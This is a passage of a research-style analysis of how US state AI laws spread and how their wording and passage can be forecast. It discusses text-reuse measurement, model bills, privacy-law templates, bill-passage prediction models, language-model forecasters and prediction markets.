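Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, describes the states as "regulators of first resort" where Congress has been slow, first on privacy and then on AI. MultiState's *How Facial Recognition Regulation Previews AI Policy Battles* likewise treats biometric law as a guide to what comes next. The step from these precedents to a forecast that AI laws will spread widely depends on five premises:

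1. AI law is one kind of law, so one state's version can spread to the others.
2. A law written now will still suit the technology when later states consider it.
3. Industry opposition won't be strong enough to stop it.
4. Legislatures controlled by either party will pass it.
5. Congress will leave the states free to act.

AI law covers too many subjects to treat as one thing. Kohler discusses study groups, chatbot disclosure, political advertising, safety and discrimination, and a Utah law on chatbots is weak evidence about which states will regulate hiring software. Forecasters can reasonably use a separate precedent for each subject, but this makes the forecast much narrower. If AI follows autonomous vehicles, most states will act on it, but few will take the same approach.

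AI may also change so quickly that a law is out of date before the tenth state considers it. Drafters of earlier technology laws avoided this problem by keeping technical detail out of the text. California's device law requires security that suits the device, and Ohio's safe harbour relies on outside frameworks. When a framework changes, companies in Ohio have a year to adopt the changes, according to Troutman Pepper (2021). This approach works less well for frontier developer laws, which have to specify the companies and models they cover, because a threshold in dollars or computing power can become outdated.

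Earlier technology laws also faced strong opponents, though AI companies may be richer and have more at stake. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) reported that Amazon had killed or undermined protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. States have still passed most of today's comprehensive privacy laws since then. Industry seems to have influenced the content of those laws more than whether they passed. Biometrics are a less comforting precedent because the opposition may have stopped laws from passing at all. So far, California's experience with AI looks more like privacy. SB 1047 passed the legislature over what Kohler calls "furious opposition", and after the veto a lighter law took its place.

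Partisanship is a serious objection to some forecasts and a minor one to others. The insurance and autonomous vehicle laws spread through states run by both parties. CyberScoop reports that even on biometrics, Republicans introduced bills in four states and Democrats in eight. AI rules for political advertising also have support from both parties, since California and Florida each enacted disclosure requirements in 2024. But frontier developer laws have so far passed only in states with Democratic governments, and Parinandi and colleagues found a party gap in votes on AI bills that protect consumers. Forecasts based on precedents that crossed party lines will probably overstate how easily such laws will spread.

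Federal preemption could stop the process even if the other four premises hold. The insurance model law spread under a similar threat and is usually cited in reply, but it offers little reassurance about AI. Insurance commissioners could hope that uniform state laws would keep Congress out. If federal politicians object to states regulating AI at all, each new state law gives them another reason to step in.

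A forecaster might give each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true would then be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one of them failed, AI laws could still spread, but probably to fewer states or in more varied forms than the precedent suggests.

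## What the next law will say: copied text, templates and amendments

Even if AI laws spread widely, each new one may differ from the last. To predict a new law's wording, a forecaster looks for the template, the model bill or earlier statute its drafters worked from, and estimates which parts they will change. Finding the template can mean comparing one bill with thousands of others, so researchers use software to measure text reuse, the wording two bills share.

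### Measuring shared wording

Suppose bills in two states contain these invented sentences:

- An operator shall notify the user every two hours that the AI chatbot is not human.
- An operator must notify a user every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

A search for identical passages in the two chatbot sentences finds at most four words in a row, "chatbot is not human". Local alignment, an algorithm that biologists designed to compare genetic sequences, finds much more because it tolerates small differences. It lines up the words of two texts in order, adds points for each match, subtracts points for each mismatch or gap, and returns the pair of passages with the highest score. If a match adds two points and a mismatch or gap subtracts one, the chatbot sentences score 20, because twelve words match, three pairs differ ("shall" and "must", "the" and "a", "two" and "three"), and "AI"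 has no counterpart. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) applied local alignment to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015.

Fuzzy matching counts the characters someone would have to insert or delete to turn one sentence into the other. In a common version, the similarity is twice the number of characters the sentences share in the same order, divided by their combined length. Here that is 2 × 71 / (83 + 79), or 88%.

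Cosine similarity ignores word order. It counts how often each word appears in each text and compares the two lists of counts, *a* and *b*:

cosine similarity = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

The result is 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions and 0 for texts with no words in common. The chatbot sentences score 0.79.

All three methods would miss a paraphrase such as "People must receive regular reminders that they are talking to a machine." Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to passages, can catch it because passages with similar meanings get similar lists. But two bills on the same subject can also get similar lists even if neither drafter saw the other's text, so embeddings are better for finding similar policies than for proving copying.

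Two provisions can have a high similarity score but different legal effects. "An individual may bring a civil action for a violation of this act" is 97% similar, by characters, to the same sentence with "may not" in place of "may".

Boilerplate causes false matches. Suppose a chatbot bill and a bill on fishing licences both end with "If any provision of this act is held invalid, the remainder of the act is not affected." All 17 words match, so the pair scores 34, well above the chatbot sentences. Linder and colleagues correct for this by comparing each matched passage with a random sample of 1,000 others:

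adjusted score = score × (1 − average cosine similarity to the sample)

If the standard clause has an average similarity of 0.7 to the sample and the chatbot passage has 0.2, their adjusted scores are about 10 and 16, which correctly ranks the chatbot passage higher.

To test the method, the researchers took 1,000 bills that the NCSL had already grouped by subject and checked whether shared text could identify the groups. Only 6% of the pairs of bills belonged to the same group. The researchers scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method finds more of the true pairs with fewer false ones. Random guessing scored 0.06, cosine similarity 0.15 and alignment 0.17. At high thresholds, most of the pairs that alignment flagged were correct, but it found very few of the true pairs. A high alignment score is therefore good evidence that two bills propose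 similar policies, but a low score is only weak evidence that they don't.

Text reuse also gives some support to the network that Desmarais and colleagues inferred from adoption dates. Pairs of states linked in that network had alignment scores about 46% higher than other pairs, adjusted for how many years of bills were available.

### Who copies, and from whom

Interest groups write model bills partly because legislators are short of time and staff. Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, collected every state law limiting insurance coverage for abortion and every "stand your ground" law on using force in self-defence. They used cosine similarity to link each law to the text it most resembled. On both subjects, an interest group's model was more central to the resulting network than any state's law. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law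 had a similarity of 0.948 to a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that promotes limited government and free markets.

*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) reports a score of 0.88 for the same Oklahoma law against Florida's. Florida passed its law before ALEC issued its model, so a researcher who compared only state laws might have concluded that Oklahoma copied Florida directly. Oklahoma also extended the protection to people who use force at work. A forecaster with the right template would have predicted nearly all of the law's words but missed this large change in its scope.

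These two subjects can't show how often templates succeed, because both had a model bill and the study covered only enacted laws. *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (Hayes, 2020) cites estimates that legislators introduce about 1,000 bills based on ALEC models each year and that 14% to 20% of them pass.

Hansen and colleagues studied a wider range of policies, comparing each of nearly 400 laws on 12 subjects, adopted between 1982 and 2014, with the most similar earlier law. Less professional legislatures, meaning those with shorter sessions, smaller staffs and lower pay, copied more. On a scale from 0 to 100, the predicted similarity was about 21 points higher in New Hampshire, the least professional, than in California, the most professional. The gap was 14 points using a second index of professionalism. Similarity was about nine points higher when an interest group's model existed,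 but the difference between legislatures appeared with or without one.

This is better evidence than the city smoking laws for the idea that part-time legislatures imitate more, though the reason they do is less certain. Small staff budgets looked like the main cause, but their effect was not significant when the researchers used a statistical model with weaker assumptions.

Research on who introduces model bills is mixed. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* (Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, 2015) traced nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group and found more of them where legislatures lacked resources. But Jansa and Garrett cite work by Mary Kroeger finding that legislators with more experience and resources were the most likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both findings could be true if, in legislatures with few resources, the best-equipped members have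 the closest ties to such groups.

Hansen and colleagues also found that the later a state adopted a law, the more closely its text resembled earlier ones, which they interpreted as states settling on a common text. Part of this pattern may come from how they measured similarity. The thirtieth state to adopt has 29 earlier laws to resemble, while the second has only one, so the thirtieth will tend to have a closer match even if its drafters copied no more than the second state's did.

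Copied mistakes are useful clues to a bill's source. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error that lawmakers had copied from an ALEC model bill.

### Breach notification: a common trigger and varied duties

Hayes read the breach notification laws of all 50 states and the District of Columbia as they stood at the end of 2018 and coded them on 121 traits. The laws define a breach in very similar ways but vary much more in what they require a company to do about one.

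| Provision | Laws with it, out of 51 |
| --- | --- |
| Covers unauthorised acquisition of data | 50 |
| Treats encrypted data differently | 50 |
| Excuses employees who obtain data in good faith | 48 |
| Requires notice to credit reporting agencies | 36 |
| Requires notice to the attorney general or another agency | 32 |
| Refers to harm to the data's "security, confidentiality, or integrity", without further conditions | 28 |
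| Specifies what a notice must contain | 25 |
| Requires reasonable security practices | 16 |

Many states also define personal information the same way, as a name combined with a social security number, driver's licence number or financial account details. Drafters probably had little reason to rewrite a definition that few people opposed, whereas each extra duty imposed costs and drew objections.

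Small changes to a shared definition can still matter. Nine laws cover only incidents that "materially" compromise the data. Nine states seem to require notice whenever a breach exposes personal information, while most others require it only if there is also some risk or injury. Two bills with very similar text could therefore require notice after very different numbers of breaches.

The table describes the laws as they stood in 2018, after years of amendments. *Red, blue & purple data breach laws* finds that the laws became stricter after enactment, where stricter means shorter reporting deadlines and the inclusion of biometric and health data. A forecast of a law's content therefore has to specify whether it concerns the text a governor signs or the text in force several years later.

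### Why states copied a bill that Washington never passed

California passed the first comprehensive privacy law, but the other 18 states with such laws at the end of 2025 all followed the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that repeatedly failed in Washington State from 2019 onwards. BSA's *Models of State Privacy Legislation* (2025), a chart from a software industry group, also counts Florida and shows the same pattern, with 19 of 20 laws sharing one basic structure.

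Francis attributes this partly to how California's law came about. It began as a proposed ballot measure, which its backers withdrew when the legislature hurriedly passed a similar bill. The original law lacked standard features of privacy laws elsewhere, such as a right to correct inaccurate data. Voters rewrote much of it in 2020, and regulators then added detailed rules, so the text kept changing while other states were looking for one to copy.

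Washington's sponsors kept revising and reintroducing their bill too, but after Virginia enacted a version in 2021, other states had a finished statute to work from. The Washington model was also simpler to administer because it relies on the attorney general, an office every state already has, whereas California has a dedicated privacy agency. Industry lobbying for the Washington model is another explanation, and the similarity of the texts can't show how much each factor contributed.

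The first state's law may be a poor guide to what later states' laws will contain. California's law may well have prompted other states to act, as legal scholars whom Francis cites have argued, but those states took most of their wording from elsewhere.

The states that followed Virginia kept most of its law's structure. Companies that decide how to use personal data are "controllers", and those that handle it for them are "processors". People can see, correct, delete and move their data, and can opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Most of the laws define precise location as a position accurate to within 1,750 feet, an arbitrary number that drafters would be unlikely to choose independently. Colorado uses California's figure of 1,850 feet.

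Other provisions changed as the model spread. Virginia counts an exchange of data as a sale only if money changes hands, while Colorado, borrowing from California, also counts "other valuable consideration". Colorado and Connecticut required companies to honour opt-out signals, which a browser or device sends automatically. Maryland set a stricter limit on data collection than usual, tying it to what a company needs to provide the product a customer requested.

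Amendments have often tightened the laws. Utah added the right to correct data in 2025. That year Connecticut extended its law to organisations of any size that handle sensitive data, with an exception for payments, and widened the right to opt out of automated decisions. BSA lists Colorado amendments on children's data, biometrics and data from the nervous system. Six states' laws also change without a new vote, because they set an expiry date for the cure period, during which a company can fix a violation before the attorney general sues.

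### AI bills and three templates

AI bills have copied far less from known templates. Pham and colleagues compared their 1,804 state and federal bills with three model bills, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, ALEC and, reportedly, the human resources software company Workday. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences, each ten words or longer, had 80% fuzzy similarity to text in the bill.

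| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress and four states |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Six states |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Four states |

Even if no bill matched more than one model, the 25 matches make up only 1.4% of the bills.

The fall in bills resembling Workday's, from five to one, is weak evidence of a trend. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition in 2024 may have contributed, but their data cover only part of 2025. There were also only six bills in total. If each had been equally likely to appear in either period, there would have been an 11% chance of at most one in 2025.

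Matching text doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee published its model in December 2023, yet four matching bills date from that year. The committee may have borrowed from those bills, or the model and the bills may all have drawn on an older text. Workday's model became public only in March 2024, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had influenced the matching bills of 2023 or they had influenced it.

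The ten-sentence rule is good at finding near-copies, such as the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress that follows the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence by sentence but leaves out its part on data security. The rule also misses a lot. Reporters at The Record, a news site, had linked Connecticut's SB 2 to the Workday model, but the bill fell short of the threshold. Long bills were harder to match because the researchers trimmed those over 5,000 words to the passages around AI-related terms, keeping 23% of the text on average.

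Above all, the rule can't detect a borrowed definition, which may be only one sentence long. Many AI bills on hiring, lending and housing cover decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". Francis traces that phrase from the European Union's privacy law through the state privacy laws to the AI bills. Such a phrase can determine which companies a bill covers, but it would add at most a sentence or two to the bill's match count. Borrowed structure is just as hard to detect. Two bills might require a developer to assess risks, tell customers and report to the attorney general, in that order, without sharing a sentence.

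Direct comparisons of AI bills give a similar result. Kim's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, covers more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. She found that sponsors often reintroduced their own state's earlier bills and that near-identical bills appeared within a single session. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2026), a conference summary of what seems to be the same data, describes copying across states as rare and mostly limited to definitions.

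The last AI bill that a state's legislature failed to pass may therefore be the best guide to its next one. Forecasters should also not count matching House and Senate bills as separate cases of copying.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the heavy copying that Hansen and colleagues found. They studied enacted laws on subjects that many states had already taken up, whereas most of the AI bills never passed and their subject is new. A governor or a second chamber can also bring a bill closer to an existing law late in the process, as happened when New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. Studies of introduced bills would miss that kind of copying.

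### Forecasting one provision at a time

Once several states have acted, definitions and structure are the easiest parts of a statute to predict. In a privacy law, enforcement by the attorney general is nearly as easy to predict. Scope is harder, because a drafter can keep a definition and then exempt banks, charities or small firms. Numerical thresholds are harder still. Many privacy laws apply to companies that handle the data of 100,000 residents, but states keep trying other numbers, and New York added its $500 million revenue threshold for AI developers only after the legislature had passed the bill.

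Private lawsuits cause the most conflict, yet it is easy to predict how enacted privacy laws will treat them. None of the 18 laws that follow the Washington model allows them, and California allows them only for data breaches. Bills that would allow them tend to stall or lose the provision before they pass.

The table below tests such forecasts on privacy laws that follow the Washington model, treating each provision as a yes-or-no question. It uses the 11 laws from 2021 to 2023 to predict which of the provisions that Francis lists appear in the seven laws from 2024. Each forecast is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *k* of the *n* earlier laws have the provision. Adding 1 and 2 keeps a forecast from reaching 0% or 100% on so few cases.

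| Provision | 2021–2023 laws with it | Forecast | 2024 laws with it | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals can sue | 0 of 11 | 8% | 0 of 7 | 0.006 |
| Broad power to write regulations | 1 of 11 | 15% | 1 of 7 | 0.123 |
| General limit on data collection | 9 of 11 | 77% | 6 of 7 | 0.130 |
| Companies must honour opt-out signals | 6 of 11 | 54% | 5 of 7 | 0.235 |
| Guaranteed cure period with no expiry | 6 of 11 | 54% | 2 of 7 | 0.268 |

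The average Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for giving every provision a 50% chance. A forecaster who assumed that each new law would copy all five of Virginia's choices would have scored 0.34. States kept the template's structure but changed the disputed provisions, so finding the template was not enough to predict those provisions. The test is slightly generous because the list describes the laws as they stood in late 2025, and a forecaster in 2023 would not have known about later amendments.

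The forecasts for the most disputed provisions improve when they use information about the state. Five of the six earlier states with Republican legislatures guaranteed a permanent cure period, compared with one of the five with Democratic legislatures. Applying the same formula to each group gives forecasts of 75% and 29%, and the Brier score for that provision falls from 0.268 to 0.145. Testing many state traits would eventually turn up one that worked by chance, but DellaVigna and Kim's findings were a good reason to try party first.

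Some provisions also tend to appear together. Nine of the ten laws without a permanent cure period require companies to honour opt-out signals, but only two of the eight with one do. If the two choices were treated as independent, the estimated chance that a law would require the signals and have no permanent cure period would be 34%, but half of the 18 laws fit that description. Once a committee settles one of these provisions, forecasters should revise their forecast for the other.

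A pending bill's text usually deserves more weight than the base rate. The formula above, applied to the 18 laws, gives a 5% chance that a new privacy law will let individuals sue, and none of the four 2026 laws does. But 5% is too low for Massachusetts, where the House has already passed a bill that allows such suits.

These forecasts are conditional on the bill becoming law. A bill with a 30% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 5% chance of allowing private lawsuits has a 1.5% chance of becoming a law that allows them. A forecaster should score the 5% only if the bill passes, and should report the 30% separately so that a good forecast of the bill's passage doesn't obscure a bad forecast of its content. A range works better for numbers such as a revenue threshold, as it does for the number of adopters.

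The choice of reference class for AI laws matters as much here as it does for adoption. Based on privacy laws, a new AI statute is very unlikely to let individuals sue. The chance is higher based on biometric laws, since one of the three states with them allows such suits, though three laws are very few to go on.

A bill's text can also change completely before it passes. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act began as a seven-page proposal to help military personnel with mortgages, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. The enacted version was about 900 pages on health care.

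## Whether a given bill will pass: predictive models and their accuracy

A forecast of a bill's wording matters only if the bill becomes law, and most bills don't. Researchers have built models that estimate a bill's chances of passing from its sponsors, committee, text and progress so far. Their reported accuracy varies widely, partly because some models use information that isn't available when a bill is introduced.

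### Getting out of committee

Most bills in Congress die in committee, usually without a public explanation. *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) covers the 51,762 bills introduced in the House of Representatives from 1993 to early 2011, of which 13% got out of committee. Nearly 90% of the bills that a committee recommends survive the floor vote, so whether a bill passes the House depends mostly on the committee's decision.

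The researchers estimated each bill's chance of survival using logistic regression, the same method used in the logit model of state adoptions. Their simplest model used the sponsor's identity, party, home state and role on the committee, along with the month and year of introduction. The most influential factor was whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. Depending on the Congress, bills from majority members were roughly two to five times as likely to survive as those from other members.

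Yano and colleagues then added the bills' text to the model in several ways. In one version, they used the committee chair's past votes on bills with similar wording to estimate how the chair would vote on a new bill. In another, they gave the model the words of the bill directly. They fitted every version to bills from the Congresses of 1993 to 2008 and tested it on the 6,571 House bills of the next Congress, 828 of which survived committee.

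| Information in the model | Survivors found, of 828 | False alarms | Wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (predict that every bill dies) | 0 | 0 | 12.6% |
| Sponsor and timing | 119 | 69 | 11.8% |
| The same, plus the chair's estimated vote | 232 | 111 | 10.8% |
| Sponsor and timing, plus the bill's words | 287 | 106 | 9.8% |
| Everything | 314 | 120 | 9.6% |

The full model still missed more than 500 of the surviving bills. Its balanced accuracy works out to 68%, compared with 57% for the model without text and 50% for predicting that every bill dies. The improvement appeared in two Congresses, with the full model cutting the error from 11.8% to 8.9% for the 2005–2006 Congress and from 14.5% to 10.9% for the next.

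Many of the words that predicted survival came from minor bills. "Designate" and "located", for example, appear in the titles of bills that name post offices. Words such as "energy" and "security" predicted failure. Yano and colleagues suggest that members sponsor some bills on such issues to take a public position, with little hope of passing them. Words about taxes also predicted failure, which the researchers attribute to committees folding many tax bills into larger ones. A folded bill counts as dead even if its contents become law, so an AI bill whose provisions ended up in a budget would also count as dead.

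In this study, the share of bills that committees recommended ranged from about half in Appropriations to 7% in Ways and Means, the tax committee. Yet including the committee as a model input made the predictions worse. The researchers suspect that a committee's record in some Congresses poorly predicts its record in others.

### Becoming law in Congress

Few bills that get out of committee are enacted, so enactment is a rarer event to predict than leaving committee. In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, Nay (2016) tested forecasts of enactment on 68,863 congressional bills from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 (under 4%) became law.

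His text model uses two small neural networks that learn to predict each word from the words around it, one trained on enacted bills and the other on failed ones. For each sentence of a new bill, he compared how well the two networks predicted the wording, then used Bayes' rule to combine that comparison with the past enactment rate. For example, if the past rate is 4% and a sentence is twice as probable under the network trained on enacted bills, the estimated chance of enactment rises to 7.7%. The bill's score is the average of these estimates across its sentences.

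A separate model used only context, such as the size of the sponsor's party, the sponsor's seniority and committee position, the number of cosponsors, and the bill's subject and length. A third model combined text and context. Nay trained each model on earlier Congresses, used it to predict whether each bill in the next one would be enacted, and repeated this for seven Congresses. He ran the whole process twice, first with the earliest version of each bill and then with the latest. As a baseline, he used the past enactment rate of the chamber where a bill began as its predicted probability of enactment.

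| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past enactment rate | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Earliest version: text | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.154 |
| Earliest version: context | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.131 |
| Earliest version: both | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.122 |
| Latest version: text | 0.93 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
| Latest version: context | 0.87 | 0.028 | 0.118 |
| Latest version: both | 0.96 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

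At introduction, context predicted enactment better than text on all three scores (AUROC, Brier score and log loss). Text alone ranked newly introduced bills much better than the past enactment rate did, but barely improved on that rate by Brier score or log loss. With the latest versions of the bills, text beat context on AUROC and Brier score, but not on log loss.

The scores for the latest versions probably overstate what a forecaster could achieve. For 87% of bills, the latest version was also the first because the bill never got any further, so a revised text is a sign that a bill has already advanced. A forecaster in the middle of a session can see that a bill has been revised, but she can't know whether the current version is the last. Nay also found that longer bills were less likely to pass when he used the earliest versions and more likely to pass when he used the latest, which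 fits the idea that successful bills grow as they advance.

The combined model gave the Affordable Care Act a 23% chance of passing based on its earliest text and a 60% chance based on its latest, against a past enactment rate of 5%. But the earliest text was still a short housing bill for military personnel, so the 23% was not a forecast about health care. The model did better on later attempts to repeal or amend the Act, giving 96% of them a chance below the past enactment rate. None of the 296 other bills with the Act's name in their titles passed.

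### Reaching the floor in the states

State legislatures are a closer match for AI bills, and the largest study of them is by Eidelman and colleagues. They built separate models for each chamber in every state. The only text they used was each bill's official title and description, which together average about 35 words. The table shows averages across the states.

| Information in the model | Accuracy | Log loss | AUROC |
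| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (predict the more common outcome) | 68% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Title and description | 73% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Sponsors | 76% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Committee and basic facts about the bill | 81% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Committee, basic facts and sponsors | 85% | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Everything known at introduction | 86% | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| The same, plus later legislative events | 94% | 0.16 | 0.97 |

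These models predict whether a bill will reach the floor of its first chamber, which happens much more often than enactment. In Congress, 13% of the bills in this dataset reached the floor, while under 4% of the bills in Nay's became law. If state AI bills reach the floor about 41% of the time, as other state bills do, and 12% of all state AI bills become law, then one that has reached the floor has roughly a 29% chance of enactment.

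The study's ten-fold cross-validation was also an easier test than predicting a future session. It splits the bills into ten parts, fits the model to nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been tested. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't separate the parts by date, so a model can learn from a committee's decisions in March and then "predict" what the same committee did in April. This is a concern because much of the accuracy came from committee information, and Yano and colleagues found that committee identity didn't carry over as a predictor between Congresses. The 86% would probably fall in a test on later sessions, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

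The 94% figure relies on data from later events, including amendments, votes and the committee's decision on the bill, right up to floor action. A favourable committee report is often the last step before the floor, so much of the model's extra accuracy comes from data on the process it is supposed to predict. The model is still useful for following a bill week by week, but its 94% accuracy is little guide to the bill's chances in January.

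The facts that help predict whether a bill will pass also differ by state. Sponsor information alone raised accuracy by 30 percentage points or more in Oklahoma, Texas and Ohio. The title and description added at least 15 points in Oregon and Tennessee, but in Connecticut, Idaho and New Jersey, predictions based on them were less accurate than always predicting the more common outcome. Bipartisan sponsorship ranked among the five most useful sponsor facts in Missouri and Virginia, but below 200th in Minnesota and Pennsylvania. A forecaster who learned from Virginia that AI bills need a sponsor from each party could badly misjudge a bill's chances in Minnesota.

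### Language models and 99 AI bills

Newer systems get a probability directly from a large language model, without fitting a regression to thousands of old bills. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 99 AI bills, of which 38 had been adopted and 61 had failed. The models received each bill's summary and provisions and, in some versions, a list of dated events that had preceded it. The researchers also told the models that 14 of 558 AI bills in Congress, or 2.5%, had become law.

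| Method | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Jurisdiction only (is the bill a US federal one?) | 0.86 |
| Bill text | 0.80 |
| Bill text and prior events | 0.89 |
| Eight language-model agents, three rounds of discussion and a synthesis | 0.96 |

The jurisdiction rule predicts well because Congress enacts almost none of its AI bills, while the other governments in the sample enacted many of theirs. Forecasts based on the text of the bills were less accurate. But the rule can't show which bills in a single legislature are more likely to pass, since it gives all of them the same forecast.

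Adding prior events improved on the rule by three points, or only about two to four of the 99 bills. The entire gain came from the 36% of bills that had any events on record. The researchers drew candidate events from published analyses, and writers may pay more attention to bills that pass, so having any recorded events could itself be a clue to the outcome.

The 0.96 score does not come from a clean forecast, because the language models may have been trained on the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which the future can leak into a test. In feature leakage, the inputs contain information from after the forecast date. In parametric leakage, the model's training data include the outcome. Le and colleagues report that the eight-agent system used models trained after 64% of the bills. They also lack complete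 records of which models and bills some of the tests used, and they say the scores don't come from a fully controlled forecast.

Feature leakage may also have affected the 0.89. The researchers audited prior events for 50 policies and kept 289 whose quotations they could verify. Of those, 229 came from analyses published after the bill's date. An analyst who knows a bill passed will tend to mention the events that seem to have led to its passage.

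Published training dates don't fully protect against the problem either. Le and colleagues asked several models six questions about events from 2023 onwards. On four of them, GPT-3.5 gave answers containing a term specific to the outcome, even though its training data supposedly ended in September 2021. Another approach is to tell the model to ignore later events. *Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4o whether 10,000 congressional bills would pass, and one version of the prompt told it to use only information available when the bill was introduced. But an instruction can't remove an outcome from the training data, and the answer doesn't show whether the model complied.

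Even a clean 0.89 would be less useful for predicting AI bills than it sounds, because 38% of the sample passed and far fewer AI bills do. Suppose a model correctly classifies 89% of enacted bills and 89% of failed ones. Among 1,000 federal AI bills, of which 25 become law, it would predict passage for 22 of those 25 but also for 107 bills that fail, so only about one in six of the bills it predicted to pass would do so. At the 12% enactment rate of state AI bills in 2025, about half would.

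### What helps AI bills pass

Two studies examine which AI bills pass, but neither tests a forecast. Brookings covered 386 state bills as of 20 October 2025. Of the 114 on responsible governance, 44 (38.6%) had passed. The rate was 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust, and lower for bills protecting individuals. A forecaster could use these as separate base rates, but they were not final. Most of the bills that had not passed were still listed as active and could either pass or die with their sessions.

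To compare the states, Brookings used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of traits that go with an outcome. The six traits were income, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, the business environment, the governor's party and how the state votes. Four combinations went with bills not passing:

- a weak business environment
- low workforce skills
- high income and Democratic-leaning voters
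- a Democratic governor and Republican-leaning voters

The study's explanations for these patterns are mostly speculation, as it often acknowledges. For example, it suggests that technology companies may stall bills in rich Democratic states. The main limit for forecasting is that every trait describes a state, so two AI bills in the same legislature get the same prediction even if the majority leader sponsors one and a new member of the minority sponsors the other. Brookings planned to repeat the analysis after the 2026 sessions. The repeat would test predictive accuracy only if it applied the 2025 combinations unchanged to the 2026 bills, instead of finding new combinations that fit that year.

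Kim's dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, uses facts about individual bills. In her logistic regression, bills were significantly more likely to pass if the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. More cosponsors, more technology jobs in the state and greater institutional capacity were also associated with passage, while a higher Republican share of the presidential vote, a more educated population and a larger economy were associated with failure.

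The result for large economies seems to contradict Parinandi and colleagues, who found tentative signs that states with a larger share of the national economy were more likely to adopt an AI law. Both findings can be true if large states introduce many more bills. If bills pass or fail independently, a state with 40 AI bills that each have a 5% chance of passing has an 87% chance of passing at least one, while a state with five bills at 15% each has a 56% chance. The first state is therefore more likely to adopt an AI law, even though each of its bills is less likely to pass.

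Cosponsor counts also depend on when they are taken. In Nay's data, the median bill had two cosponsors at first and six in its latest version. If a study counts cosponsors at the end of a session, some of them may have joined because the bill was already advancing. A forecaster working in January can use only the cosponsors who have signed on by then.

A strong association can also barely improve a forecast. In a hypothetical set of 600 AI bills, half have politically aligned sponsors, and 15% of those bills pass, compared with 5% of the others. The difference is highly significant, and the aligned bills are three times as likely to become law. But including sponsor alignment in the forecast improves the Brier score only from 0.090 to 0.0875, less than 3%, and the AUROC is 0.64. No bill has more than a 15% chance of passing, so a yes-or-no forecast would still be "no" for all 600. These scores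 are also calculated on the same bills used to estimate the percentages, and they would probably be worse on new bills.

### Markets, professionals and AI forecasters

People who follow a legislature may know things that no dataset contains, such as whether a committee chair has promised the sponsor a hearing. Prediction markets are one way to collect this knowledge. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance.

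*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market-based forecast of the national presidential race was more accurate than every poll-based model. Markets on individual House districts were less accurate, where trading was light and the exchange Kalshi ran the contracts for only six days. A market on a committee bill in a small state would probably attract even less trading.

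Prediction markets can be especially inaccurate for bills that are unlikely to pass. Suppose a bill has a 2% chance of passing, and a contract that pays $1 if it passes trades at 6 cents. A trader who bets against the bill must put up 94 cents for an expected gain of 4 cents, then wait until the session ends. Few people will bother, so the price can stay at three times the true chance.

There seems to be no published record of how accurate prediction markets have been on AI bills. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) studies the calibration of Kalshi and Polymarket, but it groups contracts into broad domains such as politics and sports. Elections attract heavy trading and polling, so good calibration across politics wouldn't show that prices for bills are reliable.

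AI forecasters have improved quickly on general questions. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested 12 language models on 464 questions from the second half of 2024, taken from Metaculus, a forecasting site that pays people with strong records to compete. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 overall and 0.120 on politics and governance, but a group of experts did significantly better. Lu extrapolated that models would catch up with the best human forecasters before May 2027.

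Bots caught up with professional forecasters sooner in the site's own contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still took the top four places among individual forecasters. The bots' results also depended heavily on selecting the best ones, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

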